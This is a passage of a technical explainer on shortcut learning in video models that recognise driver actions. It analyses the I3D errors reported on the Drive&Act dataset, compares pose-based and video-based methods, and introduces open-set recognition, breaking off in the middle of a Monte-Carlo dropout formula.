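# Shortcut learning and spurious correlations in video models of driver behaviour

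## How a video model learns driver actions, and what a shortcut is

Driver action recognition assigns a label such as "drinking" or "talking on phone" to a short recording of a person at the wheel. It is one function of a driver monitoring system, the in-vehicle equipment that judges a driver's attention or activity and can issue a warning. Most recent systems learn from examples. Researchers film people phoning, eating and reading in a car or a simulator, annotators label which action happens when, and a neural network learns to reproduce the labels.

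A network can predict the correct label for a reason nobody intended. If nearly everyone in the recordings who raised a hand to an ear was on the phone, the raised hand is enough to get the label right, whether or not the network detects the phone. Machine-learning researchers call such a decision rule a shortcut. This one fails when a driver scratches an ear, and at least one driver has already been fined for phone use after a similar gesture. *Real-Time In-Cabin Driver Behavior Recognition on Low-Cost Edge Hardware* (Ahsani and Khalaj, 2025) identifies the confusion of brief hand-to-face movements with phone use as a major failure of in-cabin monitoring. Showing that a shortcut caused a particular confusion is usually harder than observing the confusion.

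### A few seconds in, one label out

*Drive&Act* (Martin, Roitberg and colleagues, 2019) is a dataset of people doing side tasks in a driving simulator. It divides every labelled action into clips of three seconds or less, and a model must label each clip as one of 34 activities. The score is the share of clips labelled correctly for each activity, averaged across activities so that rare ones count as much as common ones. Random guessing scores 2.94%.

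For decades, engineers built such systems in two stages. *CNN-based Driver Activity Understanding* (Roitberg, Haurilet et al., 2020) describes this older pipeline. Experts decide what to measure (body pose, gaze, hand location, detected objects), software extracts those measurements from the video, and a separate classifier maps them to a label. This design is attractive because people can follow its decisions. If the system reports a phone call, an engineer can check whether the object detector found a phone.

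An end-to-end video model is a single network that takes the raw frames and learns both its features and its classification from the labelled clips, with no such halfway point. On the 34 activities, Martin and colleagues measured 63.64% for the best end-to-end network and 46.95% for the best system that worked from body pose and the layout of the car. The pose system's inputs explain part of that gap. It received the positions of 13 body joints and the distances from the driver's hands and head to fixed parts of the interior, such as the seats and the steering wheel. It received no information about loose objects, so a phone at the ear and an empty hand at the ear were nearly the same input.

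So the older approach can also judge a phone call by the driver's arm, but its designers know what they left out. No one chose the cues an end-to-end model uses or has a list of them.

### Filters that span time

The basic operation in many of these networks is the 3D convolution, which extends the 2D convolution used on single frames. A video frame is a grid of brightness values, and a 2D convolution slides a small window, typically 3 by 3 pixels, across it. At each position, it multiplies the nine values under the window by nine learned weights and writes the sum into a new grid. A large sum means that the patch resembles the pattern in the weights, such as a vertical edge.

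A 3D convolution slides a small block instead of a window. A block covering 3 by 3 pixels in 3 consecutive frames has 27 weights for a greyscale video. The block moves along the time axis as well as across the picture. With suitable weights, it responds more strongly to an edge moving left than to the same edge standing still. *Learning Spatiotemporal Features with 3D Convolutional Networks* (Tran, Bourdev and colleagues, 2014) points out that a 2D convolution over a stack of frames produces a single image, so the order of events is lost after the first layer, whereas a 3D convolution produces another stack that keeps the time dimension. Later layers combine the outputs of earlier ones, and the last layer gives a probability for each action.

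A filter that can detect movement responds to a still picture instead if its three time slices have identical weights. The Inflated 3D ConvNet (I3D), which performed best in the Drive&Act comparison, starts with identical weights in every time slice. Carreira and Zisserman (2017), in *Quo Vadis, Action Recognition?*, built it by taking a network already trained on photographs, repeating each 2D filter along the time axis and dividing the weights by the number of repeats, so that a video of one frozen frame gives the same result as the photograph. Training on video clips of 64 frames, about two and a half seconds, then adjusts the weights. I3D therefore begins as an image classifier that accepts video, and it can use static cues (anything available in a single frame, such as an object, the background or clothing) from the first training step.

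### The loss has no term for the right cue

During training, an optimiser changes the network's weights in small steps to reduce a number called the loss, averaged over the training clips. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which for one clip is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the annotated label. If a clip is labelled "talking on phone" and the network gives that label a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.105; at 0.5, it is 0.693.

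That formula uses only the label and the probability, so a network that responds to the phone and one that responds to the raised arm have the same loss whenever they give the same probabilities. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, add that cross-entropy encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor.

Experiments suggest that which cue a network relies on depends in large part on how easy the cue is to learn. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) built training sets in which several cues predicted the label equally well, and the networks ended up relying on simple ones such as colour. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) finds that how easily a network can extract a cue may matter more than how well the cue predicts the label, so a network can rely on a less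 predictive cue over a better one. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) gives a proof for a toy case in which the true label depends on a combination of two inputs, neither of which is any use alone, while a misleading third input correlates directly with the label. When that correlation is as strong as possible, ordinary training of a two-layer network ends with the misleading input suppressing the true pattern.

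A two-layer network is much simpler than I3D, and none of this work used drivers, but the analogy to driver video is clear. A raised forearm moves and fills much of the frame, while a phone inside a fist may be just a dark sliver, so the arm may well be the easier cue.

Newer architectures have not removed the underlying problem. In *DAOS*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) trace the field's move from 3D convolutions, which slide a small block over a clip, to video transformers, which relate distant parts of the clip directly. They also note that phoning and drinking can involve similar hand movements, and that the object distinguishes them. They therefore annotate objects frame by frame and build their model around them, which supplies information that an action label alone lacks.

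### One gesture, 1,000 clips

Suppose a training set contains 1,000 clips in which a hand is near the driver's ear. In 950 of them the driver is on the phone, and in the other 50 the driver is scratching, fixing an earring or leaning on an elbow. The rule "hand near ear means phone call" is right for 95% of these clips, and for about 95% of such clips in a test set drawn from the same recordings.

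If the model is then used in cars where only half of such gestures are calls, the same rule is right 50% of the time. It produces 500 false positives (alarms for an action that did not take place) per 1,000 gestures, compared with the 50 expected from the test set.

Training can settle on the rule because the rule alone removes most of the loss. A network that gives "phone call" a probability of 0.95 whenever a hand is near an ear has an average loss of about 0.20 on the 1,000 clips, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss. It achieves this without any information about what the hand holds, and only 50 clips push training further. In the new cars, the unchanged network's average loss is about 1.52, worse than a coin toss, because it still assigns 95% probability to its answers but is right only half the time.

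Write s for the cue (hand near ear) and y for the label (phone call). P(y|s) is the probability of the label given the cue, and the example comes down to

P_train(y|s) = 0.95, P_use(y|s) = 0.50.

A spurious correlation is a link between a cue and a label that holds in the training data but is not what makes the label true, so it can fail elsewhere. It fails when P_train(y|s) ≠ P_use(y|s), where y is the label and s is the cue. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on such a link, so it works on data like the training data but fails when the link breaks. Distribution shift is any difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) distinguishes two common forms. Under subpopulation shift, combinations that were rare in training become important, for example when many drivers scratch their ears. Under domain shift,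 the setting changes. The paper's example is tissue slides from a new hospital, and the equivalent for driver video would be a new car or camera.

The inequality alone is slightly too broad a test, because P(y|s) also depends on how common calls are. Among the 1,000 clips the odds of a call are 19 to 1. If calls became 19 times rarer relative to everything else, the odds would fall to even, though drivers moved their hands exactly as before. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) avoids this problem by asking instead whether P(s|y), the frequency of the cue given the label, has changed. By that standard, nothing would have gone wrong in the cars with fewer calls. But a false alarm is the same to the driver whatever caused it, and simulator recordings in which participants phone on instruction probably contain far more calls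 than ordinary driving. P(y|s) is therefore more useful for judging alarms, provided the test keeps the clause about what makes the label true, since a driver seen talking into a phone held to the ear is making a call however rare calls are.

### Where the term comes from

Geirhos and colleagues collected failures that researchers had earlier filed under headings such as "dataset bias" and "Clever Hans" (after a horse that appeared to understand questions but was reading the questioner's face), and argued that they were all examples of shortcut learning. In one case, a network that detected pneumonia on X-rays from several hospitals did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, partly from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals.

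In their toy example, a small network was trained to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left of the picture and the moons in the other two corners. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but when the shapes switched corners its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned location instead of shape. They therefore define a shortcut as a rule that works on test data drawn in the same way as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically, while the intended rule works on both.

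*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, draws the distinction differently. It defines a correlation as spurious when the input feature is irrelevant to the intended task, even if the correlation always holds, and a shortcut as a model's use of such a correlation to make its decision. It also separates correlations that exist in the world from those introduced by data collection. The hand near the ear involves both, since people really do hold phones to their ears, but a figure of 95% may be due in large part to a recording script that included phone calls and no scratching.

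The two definitions differ on cues that never fail. If a hand near the ear always meant a call, a model that ignored the phone would still be taking a shortcut by the survey's definition, but no test of the kind Geirhos and colleagues propose could detect it. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still has no single formal definition. Failures matter most in a safety device, which favours a definition that a test can check.

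### Errors with other causes

A model can mistake a scratch for a call without having learned a shortcut. The cause may be label noise, meaning that an annotator marked some scratches as calls and the network reproduced the mistake. Correcting the labels would fix that, but it would not help in the example above, where all 1,000 labels are correct.

Class imbalance means that some labels have far more examples than others. In Drive&Act, Martin and colleagues counted 2,797 samples of sitting still and 19 of taking a laptop from a backpack, and a network may do poorly on the laptop action because it has seen so few examples. Balancing the labels helps with this but can leave a shortcut untouched. For example, a dataset might have 1,000 clips of phone calls, 950 of them with a hand near the ear, and 1,000 clips of other actions, 50 of them with a hand near the ear. The labels are balanced, but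 a hand near the ear still indicates a call 95% of the time, because few clips show that gesture without a call. Ahsani and Khalaj treat the two problems separately in their system. They give rare classes more weight in the loss, and they add a class for grooming, including a hand on the hair, so that such gestures have their own label.

Low resolution removes evidence before the network can use it. Tran and colleagues shrank every frame to 171 by 128 pixels and trained on crops of 112 by 112. This shrinks a phone 60 pixels wide in a 1,280-pixel-wide frame to about 8 pixels. If a network makes an error that disappears when the same kind of network is trained on larger frames, resolution was at least part of the cause.

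True ambiguity is different again, because no model could do better with the same clip. Carreira and Zisserman give the example of a door in a single frame, which may be opening or closing. More frames resolve that case, but they do not help when the driver's fingers cover whatever is in the hand for all three seconds. The best output is then a calibrated probability. A practical check is to show people the clip exactly as the network receives it, at the same reduced resolution. If they cannot agree on the action, the clip is ambiguous. If they all see an empty hand and the model still returns "talking on phone", ambiguity does not explain the error.

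These causes also reinforce one another. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, models tend to learn a shortcut when the relevant feature is noisier than the spurious one. A phone blurred to a few pixels is therefore harder to recognise, and it also makes the model more likely to learn to rely on the arm instead. A single misclassified clip will rarely show which cause was responsible. That takes clips in which the suspected cue changes while the action stays the same, or the action changes while the cue stays the same.

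## An object, a hand movement or a place taken for the action: the Drive&Act study

In 2020, Roitberg and colleagues examined three networks trained on Drive&Act to find the causes of their mistakes. They traced most of them to a bias towards certain objects or movements, to activities that are close in meaning, and to activities with too few training examples. Of these causes, only the biases would be shortcuts. Judging by the error figures they published, the biases probably explain less than one would expect from this list.

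### Twelve tasks in a parked car

Martin and colleagues recorded Drive&Act in a converted, stationary Audi A3 surrounded by screens showing a simulated road, because provoking distraction in real traffic would have been unsafe. Fifteen people, four women and eleven men, each completed two sessions, for a total of about twelve hours of video. Five near-infrared cameras, which also work at night, filmed them from different positions, and a Kinect sensor recorded colour, infrared and depth from a sixth position.

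Each session consisted of 12 tasks, most of which participants did while the simulated car drove itself. One task was to find the time of a banquet in a newspaper and write it in a notebook. Participants chose how to do each task. An annotator then labelled the video at three levels of detail: the 12 tasks, 34 activities (such as "opening bottle" or "reading magazine"), and brief units that combine an action, an object and a place.

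The benchmark randomly divides its 15 drivers into ten for training, two for validation and three for testing, and averages the score over three such splits. Because no driver appears in both the training and test sets, a network cannot score well by recognising a familiar person. It can still benefit from anything shared across all 15 drivers' recordings, including the car, the camera positions and the script. For instance, the reading tasks included writing down an answer, so a newspaper or magazine was probably in view during much of the writing.

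### Three networks, one camera

Roitberg and colleagues compared three end-to-end video models on video from the front near-infrared camera. C3D, by Tran and colleagues, stacks eight 3D convolutional layers. P3D ResNet splits the 3D convolution into a 3-by-3 filter within a frame, followed by a filter across three frames. I3D starts out as an image classifier.

The Drive&Act study also ranked the 34 activities by frequency and scored the 17 more common ones and the 17 rarer ones separately. I3D had the highest accuracy on both groups. Its overall test accuracy was 63.64%, with 77.88% on the common activities and 49.41% on the rare ones. P3D ResNet reached 52.43% on the common activities and 38.20% on the rare ones, and C3D reached 47.97% and 38.86%.

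I3D's result for rare activities rises to 81.93% if a clip counts as correct whenever the true label is among the network's five highest-scoring labels. So I3D ranked the right label high for most rare clips, but in many of them it ranked another label higher.

### From gradients to a heat map

Roitberg and colleagues extended Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) from photographs to video so they could see which parts of the picture influenced I3D. A Grad-CAM heat map colours the image regions that most raised the score of the predicted class. The calculation starts from the network's last convolutional layer, whose output is a stack of feature maps. Each map belongs to one learned filter and is a coarse grid over width, height and time, with large values wherever the filter's pattern occurs.

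The first formula gives each feature map a weight:

w_k^c = (1/n) Σ_{i,j,t} ∂y_c / ∂A_k(i,j,t)

Here A_k(i,j,t) is the value of feature map k at position i, j and time t, n is the number of values in the map, and y_c is the network's score for the predicted class c, before the final step that turns scores into probabilities. The derivative is the rate at which that score changes as one value in the map increases. Its average over the map measures how strongly the pattern raises or lowers the score for the class.

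The second formula combines the maps at each position:

V_c(i,j,t) = ReLU( Σ_k w_k^c A_k(i,j,t) )

It multiplies each map's value by the map's weight and adds up the results. The function ReLU replaces any negative total with zero. Roitberg and colleagues then averaged V_c over time to get one picture per clip.

Suppose a network has only two feature maps. One responds to magazines and has a weight of 0.5 for "reading magazine", and the other responds to a moving hand and has a weight of −0.3. At the magazine, the maps have values of 4 and 1, so the weighted sum is 0.5 × 4 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.7. At the hand, they have values of 1 and 5, so the sum is 0.5 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −1.0, which ReLU sets to zero. The heatmap therefore highlights the magazine and shows nothing at the hand, even though the hand counted against the prediction.

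Averaging over time loses information too. If the magazine is visible for a quarter of the clip, its value of 1.7 falls to about 0.43, the same as for an object with a value of 0.43 throughout. Averaging also removes the order of events, and therefore much of what distinguishes putting a magazine down from holding it.

A heat map also shows only association. If the magazine is bright, the score for "reading magazine" rises with the features found in that region, but the network might have given the same label without the magazine. When a driver holds a magazine, the hand and the magazine may share the same few cells of a coarse grid, in which case the map can't distinguish between them.

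### The magazine, the writing hand and the backpack

The heatmaps generally highlighted the driver's hands and head. For eating, they highlighted both, which Roitberg and colleagues attributed to chewing, and for preparing food, only the hands. The researchers judged that I3D mostly seemed to make its predictions for the right reasons. To study the failures, they compared clips of the same behaviour from nearly the same moment, one classified correctly and the other incorrectly.

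In one of these pairs, the driver is putting down a magazine. I3D correctly labelled one clip as placing an object but labelled the other as reading a magazine. This is their example of object bias, which means predicting an action because an associated object is visible, whether or not the driver is using it. They add that the bias is often useful, since a laptop or newspaper in the scene makes the matching activity more likely. The magazine was probably also in view in the correctly labelled clip, since the two clips are so close together. If so, its presence alone did not decide the label.

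In another pair of clips, the driver is reading a magazine. I3D labelled one of them "writing", and its heat map highlighted a very small area around the hand. Roitberg and colleagues attribute the error to a specific hand movement. This is movement bias, in which a model predicts an action from a typical hand or arm movement, whatever the hand holds.

The evidence for position bias (predicting an action from where in the cabin the movement takes place) came from a different analysis. Before I3D assigns a label, it reduces the clip to a long list of numbers, its features. Roitberg and colleagues averaged these lists over all clips of each activity and grouped the averages with Ward's method. It starts with each activity in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger least increases the spread within groups.

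Many of the results were unsurprising. Opening and closing a bottle, for example, ended up side by side. But writing, talking on the phone and putting on sunglasses also formed a group, from which Roitberg and colleagues inferred that I3D had learned all three as fine hand movements. Taking a laptop from a backpack ended up near eating, drinking and preparing food. The researchers "assume that the model has learned a certain place bias" because these activities typically involve broad movements in front of the torso.

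That assumption rests on very little data. The grouping used the validation set of one division, which contains two drivers. There are 19 samples of taking a laptop from a backpack, spread over 15 drivers, so two drivers would contribute two or three on average. The "average" for this activity may therefore be based on a couple of clips.

The test results don't support the assumption either. I3D recognised this activity in only 14% of test clips and most often mistook it for "fetching an object" (36%), not eating or drinking. These percentages are consistent with a total of 14 clips, two recognised correctly and five labelled "fetching an object". I3D may have labelled some of the other seven as eating or drinking, but the published table lists only the most common confusion for each activity.

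### Nearly all the large errors start from a rare activity

These are the ten most common confusions of I3D on the test drivers, as Roitberg and colleagues report them.

| True activity | Label I3D gave instead | Share of the true activity's clips |
|---|---|---|
| Putting laptop into backpack | Placing an object | 60% |
| Preparing food | Eating | 41% |
| Opening backpack | Placing an object | 39% |
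| Looking or moving around | Fetching an object | 38% |
| Taking laptop from backpack | Fetching an object | 36% |
| Closing bottle | Opening bottle | 30% |
| Eating | Sitting still | 27% |
| Talking on phone | Sitting still | 19% |
| Opening laptop | Working on laptop | 19% |
| Closing laptop | Opening laptop | 19% |

In eight of the ten errors, the true activity belongs to the rarer half. The other two activities are eating and talking on the phone, both of which I3D labelled as sitting still, the most frequent activity. By Martin and colleagues' counts, I3D mistook a less frequent activity for a more frequent one in all ten errors.

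Class imbalance alone would produce this pattern, even without a shortcut. Konstantinou, Retsinas and Maragos (2023) report in *Enhancing Action Recognition in Vehicle Environments With Human Pose Information* that fetching an object has 40 times as many samples as taking a laptop from a backpack. A network that cannot tell the two apart and always labels them "fetching an object" is right in 40 cases out of 41, so ordinary training rewards that label.

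Models recognise a rare activity poorly when it resembles a more frequent one, but rarity alone does not make an activity hard to recognise. Drive&Act has only about 20 samples of closing the car door from outside, yet I3D recognised 73% of those in the test set. Roitberg and colleagues suggest that this activity is easy to distinguish because the person is standing outside the car.

Several of the pairs also overlap in meaning. Putting a laptop into a backpack is a way of placing an object, so the largest error in the table is an overly general label. A person might well have chosen the same one. Preparing food leads into eating, and Konstantinou and colleagues note that the boundary between them may be unclear on video.

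Object bias is hard to separate from similarity in meaning here, because Drive&Act activities with similar meanings often share an object. Opening, closing and working on a laptop all have a laptop in the picture. The laptop errors in the table could come from a network that had learned to predict some laptop activity whenever a laptop is visible, or from one that tracks the driver's hands but was trained on too few examples of a laptop being closed.

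The bottle errors present the same problem. A single frame of someone opening a bottle can look just like one of someone closing it, and I3D labelled 30% of closings as openings and 13% of openings as closings. Heavy reliance on static cues would produce such errors. But the direction of a small wrist twist is also difficult to learn from a few dozen person-minutes of video, and the difference between the two error rates matches the imbalance in the data.

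### Errors that imbalance does not explain

Class imbalance is a less plausible explanation when a model mistakes a frequent activity for a rarer one, as in both heat-map examples. Drive&Act has more samples of placing an object than of reading a magazine, and more of reading a magazine than of writing.

The best candidate for a shortcut in the study is the magazine error, in which I3D labelled clips of placing an object as "reading magazine". The two actions differ in movement and meaning and share only the magazine, and I3D chose the rarer label over the more frequent one. But the error was uncommon. I3D most often mislabelled clips of placing an object as "fetching an object", at 11%, so "reading magazine" cannot have accounted for more than that. When I3D did answer "reading magazine", it was right 89% of the time.

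Those reassuring figures come from test drivers who followed the same script as the training drivers. In that script, when a magazine was in view, the driver was usually about to read it, was reading it or had just finished. The benchmark includes no driver who keeps a magazine on the passenger seat without usually reading it, which would break the correlation. Readers also can't tell from the dataset's labels how often a magazine was visible but unused because, as Li and colleagues point out, Drive&Act lacks precise annotations of object locations.

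The published table also shows that I3D labelled 13% of writing clips as reading a newspaper. This error fits object bias, although Roitberg and colleagues do not discuss it. The script had participants look something up and then write it down, so the newspaper was probably still there. But class imbalance could also explain the error, because newspaper reading is the more frequent activity. So could true ambiguity, because people glance back at a page while copying from it.

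The evidence for movement bias is weaker. I3D labelled at most 8% of magazine-reading clips as "writing", because its most common wrong label for them was "reading newspaper", at 8%. Roitberg and colleagues were more struck that I3D confused putting on sunglasses most often with closing a bottle, when one would expect confusion with taking sunglasses off. They conclude that the network has "presumably" learned a bias towards small hand-centred movements. Class imbalance does little to explain this confusion, since closing a bottle is also in the rarer half of the activities, and neither the objects nor the meanings are alike. A shared movement is the most natural explanation left. However, the confusion affected only 5% of the clips of a rare activity, probably a handful. I3D labelled 71% of the clips correctly and spread its other errors over several labels.

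None of these errors involves mistaking a raised hand for a phone call. I3D's most common error with phone calls was to label them as sitting still, which it did for 19% of them.

Even for the magazine, the study does not show that the object causes the prediction. One way to test this would be to cover or replace the magazine in the same clip and see whether the network still predicts "reading magazine". Another would be to use clips in which the object suggests one action and the movement another, which researchers have built for general video models. Roitberg and colleagues instead recommended more varied training data, with objects in more places, so that a network learns to predict an activity only when the driver interacts with the object. Li and colleagues later recorded their dataset, DAOS, in roughly this way. Each participant performed the same actions in two sessions, with different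 object positions, action order and lighting.

### Replacing the picture with a skeleton

Another remedy is to remove the magazine from the classifier's input. A body-pose system gives the classifier only the coordinates of the driver's joints, which leaves out clothing, upholstery and loose objects. Konstantinou and colleagues also divide the coordinates by the driver's body measurements, so that tall and short people produce similar numbers. Appearance can still affect the classifier, because another neural network estimates the coordinates from the same frames, and its errors can depend on appearance.

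If a model receives only pose data, a magazine on the seat can no longer lead it to predict "reading magazine". However, the model can then only infer which object is being used from the position of the body, as with the phone at the ear.

Martin and colleagues' results give an idea of how well such guessing works. Their systems named the object separately from the action and the place. A network that received only joint positions averaged 41.72% over the 17 object categories, where chance is 5.88%. I3D, with the objects in view, reached 56.15%. Some categories are fixed parts of the car, such as the steering wheel, and hand position is a fair clue to those. Others are portable objects such as bottles, pens and phones. In these recordings, then, joint positions predict the object well above chance. A movement shortcut depends on that correlation, and a pose-only system has little else to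 use.

Pose input does not reduce position bias either. When its input included distances to parts of the car interior, Martin and colleagues' pose system identified the place correctly in 56.5% of cases, compared with 51.12% for I3D. They explain that networks like I3D often lose exact locations when they pool neighbouring values. The pose system therefore has more precise information about place than the video network and could rely on it more.

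Konstantinou and colleagues fed pose and colour video into one model to try to combine the strengths of both. Adding pose raised the average accuracy per activity on validation drivers from 65.88% to 68.40%, but in one of the three divisions it fell from 68.06% to 63.94%. Each division has only two validation drivers, so a difference that large can come from a couple of people.

The combined model also made familiar mistakes. It labelled 57% of the clips of taking a laptop from a backpack as fetching an object, and it still confused preparing food with eating and opening a bottle with closing it. Konstantinou and colleagues had partly rebalanced the training samples, but they think the rebalancing may not have gone far enough. Their video branch can also still use a visible magazine as a cue, since nothing in the combined model forces it to follow the skeleton.

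Pose-based and video-based models also had different weaknesses in more recent comparisons. Brunner and Schörkhuber (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Video- and Pose-based Action Recognition*, tested both on Drive&Act and a private dataset and found that the results differ for particular activities, such as those that depend on body motion or on the appearance of objects. Brunner (2025), in *In-cabin driver monitoring using video- and pose-based action recognition*, notes that pose models need long stretches of video, which delays the prediction.

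### Drive&Act scores in 2025 and 2026

Published scores on Drive&Act are easy to misread because papers use two measures. One is plain accuracy, the share of all clips labelled correctly, which mostly reflects the common activities. The other is the average of the accuracies for each activity, which *Spatial-Temporal Perception with Causal Inference for Naturalistic Driving Action Recognition* (2025) treats as the official measure. Konstantinou and colleagues' video-only network had a plain accuracy of 80.92% on the validation clips, 15 points above its average per activity.

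Comparing plain accuracy with averages per activity makes progress look faster than it was. Konstantinou and colleagues claim a lead of 8.01 points over earlier work, but they list their own plain accuracy beside Martin and colleagues' 2019 averages. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) also put the 2019 averages in the plain accuracy column of *Mixture-of-Modality-Experts with Holistic Token Learning for Fine-Grained Multimodal Visual Analytics*.

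The table below lists the figures under the correct heading. The I3D figures come from Martin and colleagues, and the rest come from Liu and colleagues. All are test results for the Kinect's view from the upper right.

| Model | Input | Average per activity | Plain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| I3D (2019) | Colour | 62.95% | not given |
| TransDARC (2022) | Colour | 60.10% | 76.17% |
| UniformerV2 (2023) | Colour | 61.79% | 76.71% |
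| CM²-Net (2024) | Colour | 69.76% | 83.51% |
| I3D (2019) | Colour, infrared, depth | 68.51% | not given |
| Multifuser (2024) | Colour, infrared, depth | 70.67% | 82.39% |
| CM²-Net (2024) | Colour, infrared, depth | 72.10% | 83.92% |
| MoME (2026) | Colour, infrared, depth | 73.82% | 83.94% |

On colour video, two of the newer transformers did no better per activity than I3D did in 2019. With all three kinds of input, Liu and colleagues' model, MoME, scores about five points higher than I3D did seven years earlier. Different groups trained these models in different ways, so gaps of a point or two mean little. The ten-point gap between MoME's two scores suggests that rare activities are still a weakness. *Vision-language Models for Driver Monitoring Systems* (2026) still describes the dataset as challenging because of its strong class imbalance.

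Liu and colleagues argue that in a cabin where little changes, large pre-trained transformers may rely on coarse context and overlook the small movements that define the action, which would be close to a shortcut. MoME runs a separate transformer for each kind of input and weights their outputs for each clip. An additional training objective pushes each transformer's earlier layers towards the outputs of its deepest one, which should help preserve fine movement.

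When they applied this objective to a model with a single kind of input, the average accuracy per activity rose from 63.02% to 69.18%, while plain accuracy rose only from 83.08% to 84.16%. Less reliance on context could explain this, but so could better learning of rare activities for some other reason. Liu and colleagues support their interpretation with attention maps, which show the improved model concentrating more on the regions where the action happens. Like the heat maps of 2020, these maps don't show what the model would do if the context changed.

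*T-Mask* (2025) targets static cues more directly. The method compares image patches across frames and suppresses those that barely change. The paper reports the best results on Drive&Act at the time, for both familiar and new camera views. This method should largely remove a magazine lying on the seat, but it would keep one moving from the driver's hand to the seat, which is the case I3D got wrong.

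The paper also finds that accuracy falls as the camera moves further from its training position. Martin and colleagues had found that a version of I3D trained on the Kinect's infrared images recognised only 27.49% of activities through a near-infrared camera that was also at the upper right, compared with 65.16% for a version trained on that camera.

It is unclear whether the newest models still make the same mistakes as I3D. Liu and colleagues don't report which activities MoME confuses with each other, and a model could score 73.82% whether or not it mislabels a driver putting down a magazine as reading it.

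## Gestures the model has no label for, and how confident it is about them

In every error described so far, the right answer was on I3D's list of labels. Scratching an ear is not among the 34 activities of Drive&Act, so a network trained on them has no correct label for it. I3D is a closed-set classifier, which must choose one of its known labels for every input, whereas an open-set classifier can also answer "unknown". *SMART-Vision* (2025), a survey of action recognition, notes that no dataset can cover everything people do, and that the vast majority of systems have not been tried with open-set recognition.

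### Why the nearest label wins

The last layer of the network produces one score per label, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

p_a = exp(y_a) / Σ_b exp(y_b)

Here y_a is the logit for label a, and the sum runs over all the labels. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the values add up to 1. The network predicts the label with the highest probability, and that probability usually serves as its confidence.

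Suppose a network has only three labels and the driver scratches an ear. The raised hand resembles the phone calls in the training data much more than it resembles the other two activities, so the numbers might look like this:

| Label | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking on phone | 4.0 | 54.60 | 92.6% |
| Drinking | 1.0 | 2.72 | 4.6% |
| Sitting still | 0.5 | 1.65 | 2.8% |

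The 92.6% means only that "talking on phone" fits much better than the two alternatives, not that it fits well. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so subtracting 8 from all three gives the same probabilities, even if the resulting "talking on phone" logit of −4 is far lower than any the network produces for real calls.

An obvious fix is to add a label for the gesture. Greer, Andersen and colleagues (2024), in *Driver Activity Classification Using Generalizable Representations from Vision-Language Models*, used recordings of 69 people performing 16 tasks, including phone calls with either hand and "hand on head". Their network recognised normal driving best, followed by phone calls and hand on head. So a network can learn to tell the two gestures apart when it has examples of both, at least if people perform them on request. Greer and colleagues still describe the real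 cabin as open-set and their own training as closed-set.

Ahsani and Khalaj's system raised 1.80 false alerts per minute without extra labels, and 1.20 after they added labels for easily confused activities, such as grooming and using the control panel. Keeping the old labels but requiring at least 75% probability in every frame for about a second reduced the rate to 0.55, so many of the false alerts must have been brief. With both measures the rate was 0.30, or 18 false alerts an hour. These figures cover all 17 of the system's classes, so the share due to phone labels is unknown. A driver may also rest an ear on a hand for ten seconds, which is long enough to pass the one-second rule, and new labels help only with gestures that someone anticipated.

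### Anything except driving

Köpüklü, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Driver Anomaly Detection*, trained a network to recognise normal driving and treat everything else as anomalous, rather than choose from a list of actions. They filmed 31 people in a simulator built around a BMW cockpit. The 25 training drivers performed eight distracting actions. The six test drivers performed those and 16 more, including touching the face or hair, wiping the nose, adjusting glasses and coughing.

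The network learns to give clips of normal driving similar features, and the average of those features becomes a template. A new clip counts as anomalous if its similarity to the template is below a threshold. At the threshold that gave the best accuracy, the system detected 87.13% of anomalies of familiar types and 82.52% of anomalies of unseen types.

That is a small drop, but the benchmark counts flagging a driver who touches their hair as correct. Such a system does not label the gesture as phoning, but it would still produce a needless warning if every anomaly triggered one.

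In *Real-Time Driver Monitoring Systems through Modality and View Analysis*, Ma, Sanchez and colleagues (2022) relabelled the test videos by hand to recover the names of the actions. They found two activities, yawning and looking for something, that were missing from the published list of 24. They then trained networks on normal driving and six distracting activities, and labelled an activity "unseen" whenever the network's highest score was below a threshold.

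With an overhead infrared camera, one network separated normal driving from everything else with about 92% accuracy, but it labelled only 56% of the actions absent from its training as unseen. That was the best result for any camera arrangement, and most arrangements largely failed. With an overhead depth camera, the threshold also made the network reject 45% of drinking examples as unseen, although it had trained on drinking. These networks used single frames, which may have made the task harder than it would be for a video model.

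### Open-Drive&Act: ten activities held back

Roitberg, Ma and colleagues (2020) had already tested I3D on unknown activities in *Open Set Driver Activity Recognition*. They built a benchmark called Open-Drive&Act by hiding some of the 34 activities during training. In each of ten random divisions, they kept 24 activities as known, used five unknown ones to tune the method and used another five to test it. They split the clips of the known activities into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. The paper does not mention putting different drivers in each set, as the ordinary benchmark does, so the results may be better than they would be for new drivers.

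The system first computes a novelty score for each clip. If the score is above a threshold, the system labels the clip "unknown". Otherwise, I3D assigns one of its 24 labels. The simplest novelty score uses the top softmax probability, and a low probability suggests a new activity. This fails when an unlisted action strongly resembles a listed one, as in the ear-scratching example.

The study therefore also used Monte-Carlo dropout. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units. Engineers normally use it only during training, but here it stays on afterwards, and the network labels the same clip many times with different units missing. In I3D, it acts on the features just before the final layer. The system then computes the mean and the variance of the probabilities for each label:

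E_a = (1/T) Σ_t p_a,t

U_a = (1/(T−1)) Σ_t (p_a,t − E_a)²

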